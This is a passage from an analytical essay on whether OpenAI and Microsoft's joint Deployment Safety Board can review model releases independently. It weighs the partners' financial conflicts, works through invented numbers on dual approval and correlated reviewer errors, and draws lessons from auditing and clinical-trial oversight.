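The FTC staff compared Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI to Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Their report is better evidence than the companies' own announcements because the staff obtained internal documents from all five companies. But the documents run only to September 2024, and the published report hides many names, so a finding about "at least one partnership" often can't be matched to a company.

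According to public reports, Microsoft had invested a total of $13.75 billion in its partner, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. All three held equity or a right to profits, and each partnership reportedly included a share of the developer's revenue. Each also required the developer to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud, which the FTC staff call "circular spending". One cloud company wrote that building computing capacity for its partner carried little risk, because it could sell the capacity to others or use it internally if the partner ran out of money.

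Like an ordinary shareholder, the cloud partner gains when the developer does well. It also gains each time somebody uses the model, because the model runs on its machines, and it may add the model to its own products. A release that loses money for the developer, perhaps because the price is too low, can therefore still be good business for the partner.

Control rights varied more. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. At least one cloud partner received advance notice of important decisions, and at least one developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those it sold directly. FTC staff explain that this developer could not release a new model itself before the model launched on the partner's cloud. The partner therefore already influenced release timing for purely commercial reasons. If two companies with such an agreement set up a joint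 board, its members might find it hard to tell whether a release was delayed by safety concerns or by server problems.

The cloud partners also saw much commercial information. One received its developer's weekly revenue trends and customer updates. Members from that company could come to a safety review with a good idea of what the model would earn, but probably a much vaguer estimate of the harm it could do. Even honest people tend to give more weight to a specific figure than to a vague concern.

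Amazon and Google therefore have most of the interests that Microsoft has, so a joint board between Anthropic and either of them would start with a similar conflict. The conflict may be weaker, though. Anthropic had two large cloud partners, while OpenAI had an exclusive one at the time of the study, so each of Anthropic's partners would probably gain a smaller share from any one model.

### The stakes of individual members

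OpenAI and Microsoft have not published what the joint board's members earn, but the companies' pay practices suggest that the two sides are in quite different positions. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators, shows that it spent $12.4 billion on stock awards and similar pay in the year to June 2026. Employees who stay usually receive the awarded shares gradually over four or five years. Some senior executives also receive shares based on how far they meet three-year performance goals.

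A Microsoft member with a stock award gains only a little from OpenAI's success. At the end of 2025 Microsoft's shares were worth about $3.6 trillion, and its holding in OpenAI, at the October valuation, was less than 4% of that. If OpenAI doubled in value, the member's shares might rise by a few per cent. OpenAI's employees also own shares in their company, and all of the value of those shares comes from OpenAI. A member from OpenAI may have most of their wealth in a company whose value depends on its next few models.

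Shares alone, then, should make it easier for a Microsoft member to vote against a release, but a bonus or promotion could reverse this. Someone who runs a product that needs the new model has a strong reason to approve it, however little of Microsoft's value comes from OpenAI. Judging a member's conflict would therefore require knowing their job and targets as well as their shares.

Loyalty is harder to measure. The FTC found that in at least one partnership, employees of one company could spend most of their time working inside the other. An engineer who has helped a partner's team train a model for a year may care about its release as much as the team does, but may also understand the model better than anyone else at the review. A board that excluded everyone with such ties would lose some of its best-informed members.

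Mira Murati's position at OpenAI shows how a conflict can arise within one job. As chief technology officer, she was reportedly responsible for both the company's safety teams and its partnership with Microsoft. Overseeing safety would sometimes require her to hold back a model or object when Microsoft moved too fast, but managing the partnership gave her a reason to keep Microsoft satisfied. When Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India, a complaint on behalf of the safety teams would have strained the partnership she was supposed to maintain.

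In the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, she reportedly sent the model to the board after Altman said it didn't need to go, which counts against the idea that she gave way to such pressure. But a company shouldn't rely on finding people who will do this. OpenAI could have given the two responsibilities to different executives, who would then have had to argue the matter in front of someone else. One advantage of combining the responsibilities is that an executive who deals with the partner every week is likely to hear early about a planned release.

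### Where the companies' interests differ

A second approval adds more when one company has a reason to refuse a release that the other lacks. If both companies gained and lost in the same proportions from every release, it would add little beyond a second review. Microsoft has at least two such reasons to refuse, its liability to customers and its reputation.

Microsoft puts AI models into software that businesses and governments already use for ordinary work. It warns shareholders that flawed AI, its own or a third party's, could lead to lawsuits, regulatory action and damage to its brand. Its contracts usually limit what customers can claim, but the company says it sometimes accepts larger liability "to achieve commercial objectives". Microsoft also has more to lose outside AI than OpenAI, which has no comparable older business. A bad failure in one product could make a bank or a ministry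 reconsider everything else it buys from Microsoft. After the 2023 Bing launch, it was Microsoft that had to restrict the product.

Warnings like these are weak evidence of caution, because lawyers write them to cover almost anything that might go wrong. Judging by the accounts, legal claims have so far been small compared with what Microsoft gains. At the end of June 2026 Microsoft had set aside $553 million for legal liabilities of all kinds, roughly a twentieth of what OpenAI brought Microsoft in the following quarter. The figure doesn't cover the potential losses from a rare disaster, since companies set money aside only for losses that they consider likely and can estimate. But it suggests that the routine cost of lawsuits won't make Microsoft refuse a profitable model.

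Microsoft also has a commercial reason to refuse a release. Since October 2025 it has been free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and it has invested in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on that investment in its results for the quarter to June 2026. One of the cloud companies in the FTC study described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete. A board member from such a company might exaggerate a risk to delay a rival product.

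For now this motive is probably weaker than the shared one, because Microsoft earns so much when OpenAI does well. But if OpenAI's members suspect that Microsoft is protecting its own models, they may dismiss a sincere and correct objection. The board also has to handle evidence about unreleased models. A competitor would like to see that evidence, although Microsoft's licence already gives it access to much of OpenAI's technology.

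OpenAI wanted to sell through other clouds. Its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained in an April 2026 memo that the Microsoft partnership limited OpenAI's reach among business customers, according to Index.vn. Amazon already planned to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the arrangement but took no legal action (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). In the settlement that followed, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. In exchange, it stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earns by reselling them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

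This settlement changed what a refusal by Microsoft could achieve. While Azure was the only cloud on which most customers could buy OpenAI's models through an API, Microsoft could delay those sales by not hosting a model, even if the joint board had no power. OpenAI can now offer its products on any cloud, but they still have to ship first on Azure, "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". If Microsoft could host a new model but declined because it thought the model dangerous, the exception, read literally, would not apply, and OpenAI would have to wait. Index.vn paraphrases the clause with "or" instead of "and", and on that reading OpenAI could go straight to Amazon. The contract itself may settle which reading is correct.

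The settlement also gave OpenAI less reason to approve Microsoft's releases. Microsoft used to give OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's models. Under the announced terms it no longer does, and the two companies increasingly compete for the same customers. OpenAI would still get part of the blame if one of its models behaved badly in a Microsoft product. It may therefore have become stricter about Microsoft's releases than Microsoft is about OpenAI's. Microsoft has no similar reason to be strict, because it profits from OpenAI's sales wherever they happen.

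### A worked example of dual approval

Under dual approval, a release needs the consent of both companies. The calculation below uses invented numbers, in arbitrary units of money, to show how much protection this rule can give. They are not estimates for OpenAI or Microsoft.

Suppose a release brings a company some gain and carries some probability of serious harm. A company that considers only its own interests will approve the release when its gain exceeds the probability of harm multiplied by the loss it would bear. The highest probability of harm it will accept is therefore its gain divided by that loss. Society can apply the same test using everyone's gains and losses.

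| | Gain | Loss if harm occurs | Highest acceptable risk | Expected loss at a 7% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 200 | 1,000 | 20% | 70 |
| Cloud partner | 300 | 3,000 | 10% | 210 |
| Society as a whole | 800 | 20,000 | 4% | 1,400 |

If the developer decided alone, it would accept any risk up to 20%. With dual approval, the stricter company sets the limit, which falls to 10%. This is an improvement, since the partner would stop a model with a 15% risk that the developer would have released. But a model with a 7% risk still passes. The developer expects to lose 70 and gain 200, and the partner expects to lose 210 and gain 300, so both vote yes even though society expects to lose 1,400 and gain 800.

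Both companies will accept more risk than society would because most of the harm falls on other people. The partner receives 37.5% of the total gain but bears only 15% of the total loss, so it will accept two and a half times as much risk as society would. The developer receives 25% of the gain and bears 5% of the loss, so it will accept five times as much. In general, the most risk a company will accept equals the most society would accept, multiplied by the company's share of the gain and divided by the company's share of the loss.

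The partner's veto would be sufficient if its limit fell to 4%. With a gain of 300, its loss would have to rise from 3,000 to 7,500, which is 37.5% of the total harm and matches its share of the gain. Alternatively, its loss could stay at 3,000 while its gain fell from 300 to 120. Smaller changes, such as a loss of just over 4,285 or a gain just under 210, would stop the model with a 7% risk but still let through a model with a 5% risk. A loss of 15,000 would be too high, because the partner's limit would fall to 2% and it would block a model with a 3% risk that society would be better off having.

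The best argument for dual approval is that only one company's incentives need correcting to reach society's limit, provided that company's refusal is final. In the example, the partner's incentives are easier to correct because they start closer to that limit.

The companies could undo part of this protection by striking a deal. At a risk of 11%, the partner expects to lose 330 and gain 300, so it would refuse, while the developer expects a net gain of 90. The developer could offer the partner 40 in cheaper licences or larger cloud purchases, and both would then be better off with the release. If they can always bargain like this, they behave like a single company with a gain of 500 and a loss of 4,000, and the limit rises from 10% to 12.5%. OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiate their terms often enough that such a deal is a practical possibility, though there is no evidence that they have ever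 traded a safety approval for money.

Companies can often delay a release to do more work on the model instead of abandoning it. Suppose that a delay would reduce everyone's gain by a tenth and remove the risk completely. The developer would then release immediately only if the risk were below 2%, the partner only if it were below 1%, and society only if it were below 0.4%. Both companies would now delay the model with a 7% risk. A joint board may therefore be much better at obtaining a delay than at cancelling a release, although the partner would still accept two and a half times as much risk as society.

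The example assumes that both companies know the probability of harm. They don't, and they may well make the same mistake in estimating it. The example also leaves out the worst harms, where a company can lose no more than everything it has. If the harm to society were ten times as large, at 200,000, while the companies' own losses stayed the same, society's limit would fall to 0.4% and the partner would still accept a risk of 10%.

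## Whether a joint board can be independent

A member of a joint board can be independent of one company's executives without being independent of the partnership. When Sam Altman reportedly said that GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a member from Microsoft could have objected because Altman could not fire them. A member from OpenAI would have had the same protection in objecting to Microsoft's Bing test in India. This protection is useful when one company tries to rush a release past the other, but much less so when both companies want the release, because every member then has an employer that wants it approved.

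Independence here means that the people judging a release do not depend on those who gain from it for their appointment, pay or information. People often confuse it with expertise, which is knowing enough to judge, or with impartiality, which is weighing the evidence without favouring either answer. A retired judge with no shares in either company might be independent and impartial but unable to interpret the test results. An OpenAI engineer might interpret them expertly and fairly but depend on OpenAI for a salary. A campaigner who opposes every new model would be independent of both companies but not impartial.

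### Four kinds of independence

Reviewers can be independent in appointment and pay, in access to information, in judgement, and in power to decide. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a study of the Space Shuttle's software, makes a similar distinction between technical, managerial and financial independence. Technically independent reviewers took no part in building the system and use their own test tools where they can. Managerially independent reviewers choose what to test, how and when. Financially independent reviewers have a budget controlled by somebody outside the project. A team can have one kind of independence without another. For example, the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme, but got part of its money from the programme.

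The DSB probably has little independence in appointment and pay, because each company presumably picks its own employees as members and keeps paying them. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, argue that a board is more independent if it appoints its own later members, and that a company should not be able to remove members for the substance of their decisions. They also warn that a company can use direct funding as leverage. They prefer an arrangement like Meta's, in which the company pays several years' funding in advance into a trust for its Oversight Board, the body that rules on Facebook and Instagram posts. Employees on a joint board have no such protection by default, and a company that dislikes a member's vote can pass them over for promotion without removing them from the board.

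Reviewers who work for another organisation can still depend on the developer for access to information. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff would assess its models from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can see some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and saved copies of models in training. But Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them has access to Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.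 OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Apollo's terms, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also limit what it can publish. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are reasonable for a visiting evaluator, but they give OpenAI considerable control over what outsiders learn. A Microsoft member of the DSB should be in a better position, because Microsoft could test a model itself, but the board seems to work from a prepared file.

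Independence in judgement is harder to observe from outside. The National Academies describe "embedded" reviewers who work alongside developers, use the same checklists and attend the same meetings, and who may unconsciously approve a faulty group decision. The two companies' teams seem to prepare the DSB's evidence together, which would create a similar risk. Reviewers would judge more independently if they wrote down their own conclusions before hearing anyone else's, even if their employer stayed the same.

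Even independent reviewers may lack the power to decide. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee appears to be stronger. Altman left it in 2024, and its chair, Zico Kolter, can attend the commercial company's board meetings but is not a member of that board, according to Fortune (2025). Kolter said that the committee could "request delays of model releases", which leaves unclear whether the company must comply. Microsoft's use of "review" for the DSB has the same ambiguity. Even if a contract made an outside board's decisions binding, Schuett and colleagues point out that the worst legal consequence for a company that ignored them would be liability for breach of contract.

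### The argument against

The case against the independence of a joint board goes like this:

1. A body approves a release independently only if its deciding members have no material stake in the answer.
2. Every member drawn from either company has such a stake.
3. A board made up only of such members therefore cannot approve a release independently.
4. Mutual checking does not replace independence where both companies gain from the release.

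If independence means an unbiased mind, a stake does not rule it out, because professional judgement can survive a stake. Mira Murati had plenty to gain from GPT-4 Turbo and reportedly sent it to the board anyway. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano wrote a day later that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Joining OpenAI did not stop him from criticising it, though a public warning about the whole industry is easier to give than a vote against a particular product the week before its launch.

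If independence instead describes a reviewer's position, the claim is close to true by definition. It's still worth making, because outsiders can find out who pays a reviewer but not whether the reviewer gave in to pressure. An approval by people with a stake may be correct, but a customer or a government has less reason to rely on it. Christiano took a similar view of his own appointment, writing that it was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

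It is too strict to require that an independent reviewer have no interest in the project, and engineers have not usually defined independence that way. Arthur and Nance (2000), in *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, call checking without independence "a recipe for failure" in their subtitle. But in what the National Academies call the "classical" arrangement, the reviewers typically work for the customer or for a contractor the customer hires. The US Navy had one of its laboratories write software for the Trident submarine programme while another checked it, and the National Academies judged that this successfully separated the two efforts. The Navy wanted its submarines, but it would also have suffered badly if the software had failed, so it had little reason to want a careless approval.

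Microsoft is also OpenAI's customer and could be harmed by a dangerous model, but most of the harm would fall on other people. The problem is therefore that its stake in approval is out of proportion to its stake in avoiding harm. This objection is narrower than the one in the argument, but it still applies to a joint board of OpenAI and Microsoft.

A further question is how large a stake must be to count as material. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that lead outside auditors of AI companies should hold no direct shares in the company they audit and should disclose indirect holdings, such as shares in another company that owns part of it. Microsoft shares are an indirect holding in OpenAI, so a board member from Microsoft who owns them could satisfy this shareholding rule by disclosing them.

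The member's employer is a bigger problem. Brundage and colleagues also want auditing firms to avoid depending on any one client for a material part of their revenue. They note that other fields typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but suggest that AI may need a higher one because there are so few frontier companies to audit. OpenAI brought in about 11% of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026. Microsoft is not an auditing firm and the figure covers only one quarter, but under a 10% limit Microsoft would depend too much on OpenAI to audit it. A member from OpenAI could not meet any version of these rules when reviewing OpenAI's own model.

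Companies sometimes use "independent" for staff who are separate only from the team that built the model. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), internal experts "independent from the model development team" decide whether to involve outside evaluators. That separation is useful, but the experts still work for Microsoft. Brundage and colleagues think even a company's internal audit department is not independent enough to give credible assurance on its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Microsoft 10% for its use of external auditors, because the company had written about learning from outside experts but not about independent external review. In the 2026 framework, Microsoft promises to engage "qualified third parties" in ways that suit a model's risk, which might earn a higher score.

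Broadly, every member from either company has a stake, though its size depends on the member's job and shares, and some members may gain nothing noticeable from a minor release. Adding outside members would change the argument more than these differences do, provided the board could not approve a release without them, because the board would no longer consist only of people with a stake.

In OpenAI's restructuring, the attorneys general appear to have accepted that the interests of shareholders and the public conflict in safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over the restructuring, welcomed this and says the resulting terms put the nonprofit mission first in those decisions. This approach lets people with a stake keep making decisions but obliges them to set that stake aside, which is sensible if somebody can check whether they do.

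A board whose members have a stake in the release can reduce risk without being independent. The argument against mutual checking is right that a second approval adds no protection if both companies see a hazard and both expect to gain more than they would lose. But it goes too far, because reviewers also make mistakes, and one company's team can notice something the other's overlooked even when both companies want the release. The companies' interests also sometimes conflict, so one may refuse a release for reasons the other doesn't have.

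### The strongest case for a joint board

A defender of joint boards would compare them with the limited reviews that companies permit. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits and write that the two highest are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At the top level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept a strong external board, because it would take power away from them. If the realistic alternative to a joint board is a review by OpenAI alone, adding a second company with its own engineers and reputation to protect is a clear improvement.

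The cloud partner also has unusually good technical access. It runs the computers, so it can test the model directly and doesn't need to negotiate over which employees it may call. It can also work quickly. The National Academies report that, in the US Air Force's experience, the further a review team is from day-to-day development, the longer its findings take to reach the developers. Such delays are a serious drawback when a board has to decide before a launch. An outside auditor who starts work a month before the release may find the same problem as the cloud partner, but too late.

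A cloud partner also knows how people will use the model. Microsoft writes that many risks are "heavily shaped by use case and deployment context". A model can do much more damage if a bank connects it to its payment system than if it only answers questions in a chat window, and Microsoft is more likely than OpenAI to know that one of its customers plans to do this. This knowledge helps only if someone acts on it, and Microsoft did not act on the complaints from India.

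A cloud partner's veto may also be stronger than an auditor's, because the partner can refuse to run the model, while an auditor can publish a critical report and hope that the developer listens. The threat is weaker now that OpenAI can sell through other clouds, but a refusal by Microsoft would still be expensive for OpenAI and hard to keep secret.

The case is more persuasive about what a cloud partner could do than about what it does. Microsoft's framework requires early tests for dangerous capabilities when a model falls under certain AI laws, or when Microsoft gives it further training that uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. An OpenAI model that Microsoft hosts unchanged would not obviously meet either condition, although Microsoft's broader governance programme covers every model it deploys. Unless Microsoft runs its own tests for the DSB, much of its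 technical access goes unused.

Schuett and colleagues defend ethics boards as an extra "layer of defense" that is worth having when the stakes are high, even if it duplicates other work. The same argument applies to a joint board, which can be useful without being independent of the companies, as long as it catches hazards that other layers miss.

### How often both companies miss the same hazard

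Suppose, using invented numbers, that each company's reviewers miss a certain kind of hazard 20% of the time, and that an objection from either company stops the release. The hazard gets through only when both miss it. If their errors are independent, this happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. In general, if each misses the hazard with probability *p* and the correlation between their misses is *r*, both miss it with probability *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.2, that is 0.04 + 0.16*r*.

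| Correlation between the companies' misses | Both miss the hazard | Chance that the second company misses what the first missed | Extra hazards the second company catches, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% | 8 |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 0 |

If the two reviews' errors have a correlation of 1, the second review catches no extra hazards, however skilled the reviewers are. At 0.5, it catches half as many extra hazards as it would if the errors were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) uses a similar measure, called redundancy effectiveness, for programs written by AI models. It is the gain a group of programs achieves divided by the gain expected if their failures were independent. For the two reviews here, it equals one minus the correlation.

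OpenAI and Microsoft have not published how often their reviewers miss things, so outsiders cannot tell which row of the table is closest to the DSB. It would be unwise to assume the top row. Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority output. This approach assumes that separately written programs fail independently, which Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), twenty-seven programmers at two universities wrote the same program without communicating. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and a small number of fault types caused most of the shared failures.

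Some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing them of making inaccurate statements about it. Later work by Hatton found that redundancy can bring worthwhile gains even when failures are not independent, so the experiment doesn't prove that redundancy is useless. It is safer to conclude, as Butler and Finelli did for life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that the arguments for independent failure are too weak to justify taking it as an axiom.

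The programmers in the experiment worked apart and still made related mistakes, partly because some problems are hard for everyone. Reviewers on a joint board have further reasons to make the same mistakes. They have probably had similar training, and their companies co-founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that develops shared safety standards, as OpenAI wrote in 2023. Good shared standards should help each team miss fewer problems, but a gap in them will affect both teams.

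Shared evidence is probably the greater danger. Suppose both teams read the same file, which omits the signs of a hazard 10% of the time, in which case both miss it. Suppose also that each team independently misses one in nine of the hazards the file does show. Each team still misses 20% of hazards overall, but both now miss the same hazard 11.1% of the time, a correlation of about 0.44. Adding a third team with the same file would reduce the share of hazards that every team misses only to about 10.1%, and no number of teams could bring it below 10%.

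*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes an extreme case in a system that processes a satellite catalogue. Two supposedly separate checks imported the same set of constants, so their results for a satellite's status code always matched, even when the code was wrong. The researchers found the errors when they went through the data again, partly by consulting the documentation that defined the fields. For a joint board, the equivalent would be for one company to run its own tests on the model instead of rereading the other's results.

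Deadlines also raise the correlation, because a fixed launch date puts both teams under pressure at once. Suppose that each team misses 5% of hazards when it has enough time and 35% when it is rushed, and that half of all releases are rushed. The average is again 20%. Even if the teams never talk to each other, both miss a hazard 6.25% of the time overall and 12.25% of the time in rushed releases. A board whose average record looks good could therefore be much weaker on the releases that the companies are most eager to get out.

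All these figures assume that one objection is enough to block a release. If either company could release the model on its own approval, a hazard would get through whenever at least one of them missed it, which is 36% of the time with independent errors. The figures also assume that reviewers who find a hazard object to it. Suppose that in one release out of ten, commercial pressure kept both companies from objecting, whatever their reviewers had found. The hazard would then get through 13.6% of the time even with independent errors, and perfect reviewers would only reduce that to 10%.

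## Evidence from auditing, medicine and aviation

Auditors, the committees that oversee medical research and the engineers who certify aircraft often depend on the organisations they review. Researchers and investigators have measured some of the effects, whereas the calculations above used invented figures. But these reviewers usually have support that a joint board lacks: agreed standards, a regulator's backing, legal liability for bad reviews, and recorded outcomes. If they fail despite this support, a joint board could easily fail in the same way. Their successes are less informative, because the support may explain them.

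### Auditing

A listed company pays the auditor who checks its accounts. After a series of financial scandals, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which kept this arrangement but took the choice of auditor away from the company's executives. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rule, *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*, requires American stock exchanges to refuse to list any company without an audit committee that meets its standards. Mondaq's *SEC Issues Final Rules on Audit Committee Standards* (2003) describes the main requirements. Every committee member must be an independent director and may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company on top of their pay as a director. The committee hires, pays and oversees the auditor, who reports to it directly, and it must have a procedure for handling complaints about the accounts.

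A joint board could copy part of this quite easily. Independent directors at OpenAI and Microsoft, rather than the executives who want a release, could decide the pay and promotion of each company's employees on the board. The penalty would be harder to copy, because a stock exchange can delist a company that breaks the audit committee rule, but no comparable body can punish OpenAI or Microsoft for a badly composed safety board.

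Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors favour whoever hires them. They gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five hypothetical cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle, such as when a company should record its revenue. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for a potential investor in the company.

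Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The gap is fairly small, a little over a third of a standard deviation, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about once in 27 tries. The comparison covers 130 auditors, after nine withdrew their answers. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction. The paper reports that difference as not significant (p = 0.081), but the test statistic printed beside it implies a p-value of about 0.046, so either the reported p-value or the test statistic is presumably a misprint.

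These auditors showed an effect of eight percentage points under almost no pressure. The client was imaginary, nobody could lose any business, and they did not have to justify their answers to anyone. They were also on their guard, since the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice that the Supreme Court later overturned. In real audits, auditors face much more pressure from clients, but they also have colleagues who check their work and a reputation to lose, so the real effect could be larger or smaller.

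Half the auditors had to work out the correct accounting themselves before they judged the company's version, but this made no detectable difference to the bias. The result is mildly discouraging for anyone who hopes to protect reviewers' judgement by having them write down their conclusions first. That method may stop reviewers from copying one another, but they would still know who hired them, which could bias their judgement.

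The researchers then ran two experiments, each with 112 people recruited around two universities in Pittsburgh. In groups of four, one person played the buyer of a fictional company, one played the seller, and each had an agent. After advising their own side, the agents gave a valuation that only the experimenters would see. They earned extra money if it was close to $14 million, the value set by a panel of accounting and finance professors, so they had a reason to be accurate and no reason to please their client.

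| What the experiment varied | Buyers' agents | Sellers' agents | Gap | Part of the gap that agents put down to their role | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How agents were paid | $9.8m | $17.6m | $7.8m | $1.0m | $13.7m |
| How well agents knew their client | $11.3m | $16.5m | $5.2m | $1.75m | $13.9m |

The agents knew that their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. Neither how they were paid nor how well they knew their client made a significant difference to their private valuations, and even agents paid a flat fee of $9 were biased. If the same is true of a joint board, taking away a member's shares or bonus will help less than hoped, because the member will still be acting for OpenAI or Microsoft. But each experiment had only 56 agents across six conditions, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of pay. A few dollars is also a much weaker incentive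 than an OpenAI employee's shares.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, and call the process "moral seduction". A board member's sincere assurance of impartiality is therefore weak evidence that they are impartial.

The midpoints in the table are the most encouraging figures for a joint board. The two sides' agents were wrong in opposite directions, so the average of their valuations was very close to the experts' figure. Mutual checking should have roughly this effect when two parties want different things. But OpenAI and Microsoft usually both gain from a release, so they are more like two agents for the same seller, and averaging their views would not remove their shared bias.

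The researchers chose cases for the auditors that the accounting rules did not settle, which left room for loyalty to affect the answer. Most of an auditor's work is more routine, but a joint board without a published standard for acceptable risk faces unsettled cases all the time.

Klein (2002), in *Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management*, examined whether audit committee independence was related to abnormal accruals in company accounts. Accruals are the part of a company's reported profit that has not yet arrived as cash, and they are abnormal when they differ from what a statistical model would predict for that business. Large abnormal accruals can be a sign that managers are adjusting the profit figure. Klein found smaller abnormal accruals at companies with more independent audit committees, and large increases at companies whose committees had become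 less independent.

The working-paper version, Klein (2006), found that the link was significant only among committees with less than a majority of independent directors. It found no significant link with the stricter standard set by the new rules, a fully independent committee. For a joint board, this would suggest that having a majority of outside members matters more than excluding insiders entirely, and that a single outside member among several employees would not be enough.

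This is only a correlation. A well-run company may appoint independent directors and keep honest accounts without the directors being the reason its accounts are honest. Later American and French research did not find that directors' independence affected earnings management. Expertise may matter as much as independence. Among American companies with unusually high or low abnormal accruals in 1996, aggressive earnings management was less common where the audit committee had more financial and governance expertise. An independent director who can't follow the accounts has to trust the people who prepared them, and an outside member of a joint board who couldn't interpret a test of a model would have the same problem.

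Klein's working paper also links lower earnings management to having a large outside shareholder on the audit committee. I doubt that this finding applies to Microsoft's role on the joint board, even though Microsoft also has a large stake in its partner. A large shareholder loses money when the accounts are false, so has a strong reason to catch the error. If a model harms people who have no contract with either company, Microsoft bears only a small part of the loss.

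### Medicine

An American hospital or university usually has to submit its research on people to an institutional review board (IRB), an ethics committee that often includes many of the institution's own staff. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires at least one member who has no other connection to the institution and no close relative with one, and at least one member whose main concerns are outside science. No member may help review a project in which they have a "conflicting interest", except to give information that the IRB asks for. The parallel rule in the eCFR for research that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates also forbids a board drawn entirely from one profession.

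The exception for information would let a joint board learn from the people who built a model without having them judge their own work. For example, an OpenAI engineer who had trained the model could answer the board's questions and then leave before the vote.

The recusal rule would be much harder to apply on a joint board. It works in a hospital because most members have no personal stake in a given study, so one or two can step out and leave the rest to decide. On a joint board, employees of both companies have a stake in nearly every major release, so a rule that covered that kind of stake would leave nobody to vote. A rule limited to personal conflicts, such as a bonus that depends on the launch, would not address the companies' own interest. IRBs seem to limit recusal in this way, since a hospital employee can evidently vote on the hospital's research. Their main protection against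 the institution's interest is the unaffiliated member, who can ask awkward questions but can also be outvoted.

#### Committees that can recommend stopping a trial

A clinical trial may have a data monitoring committee, a separate group of experts. Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains that the committee regularly reviews the accumulating data and recommends that the sponsor, usually a drug company, continue, change or stop the trial. Federal rules require such a committee only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot give consent. The FDA notes in earlier guidance that government agencies such as the National Institutes of Health have also required these committees for some of the trials they sponsor.

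The FDA issued guidance on data monitoring committees in March 2006 and published a draft replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, in February 2024. The National Law Review writes that, under the draft's approach, members should have no significant financial connection to the sponsor and no part in designing or running the trial. It adds that too narrow a definition of independence may exclude the researchers who know most about the subject. A joint board would face the same problem when choosing outside members, since many people who understand frontier models have worked for one of the few companies that build them.

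A monitoring committee often knows more about the results than the sponsor does. In many trials the sponsor stays "blinded", meaning it doesn't know which patients are receiving the drug, while the committee can compare the two groups. This protects the trial as well as the patients, because a sponsor that can't see the results can change the design without biasing it towards the result it wants. OpenAI and Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board (DSB) appears to know less than the companies do, since it works from a file their own teams prepared. The companies could copy the medical arrangement by sending some test results to the board before anyone in charge of the product sees them.

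Data monitoring committees give advice, and the trial's sponsor makes the decision. This resembles the weaker reading of the DSB's powers, but a drug company that ignores the advice leaves a record. According to Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*, the FDA advises committees to keep minutes of every meeting, separating open and closed sessions, and has the right to request copies after the trial. The sponsor should also consider whether it must report the reason for a recommendation, such as an unexpected rise in serious side effects. A joint board could keep the same kind of minutes, but no regulator has a right to read them.

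#### The VIGOR trial

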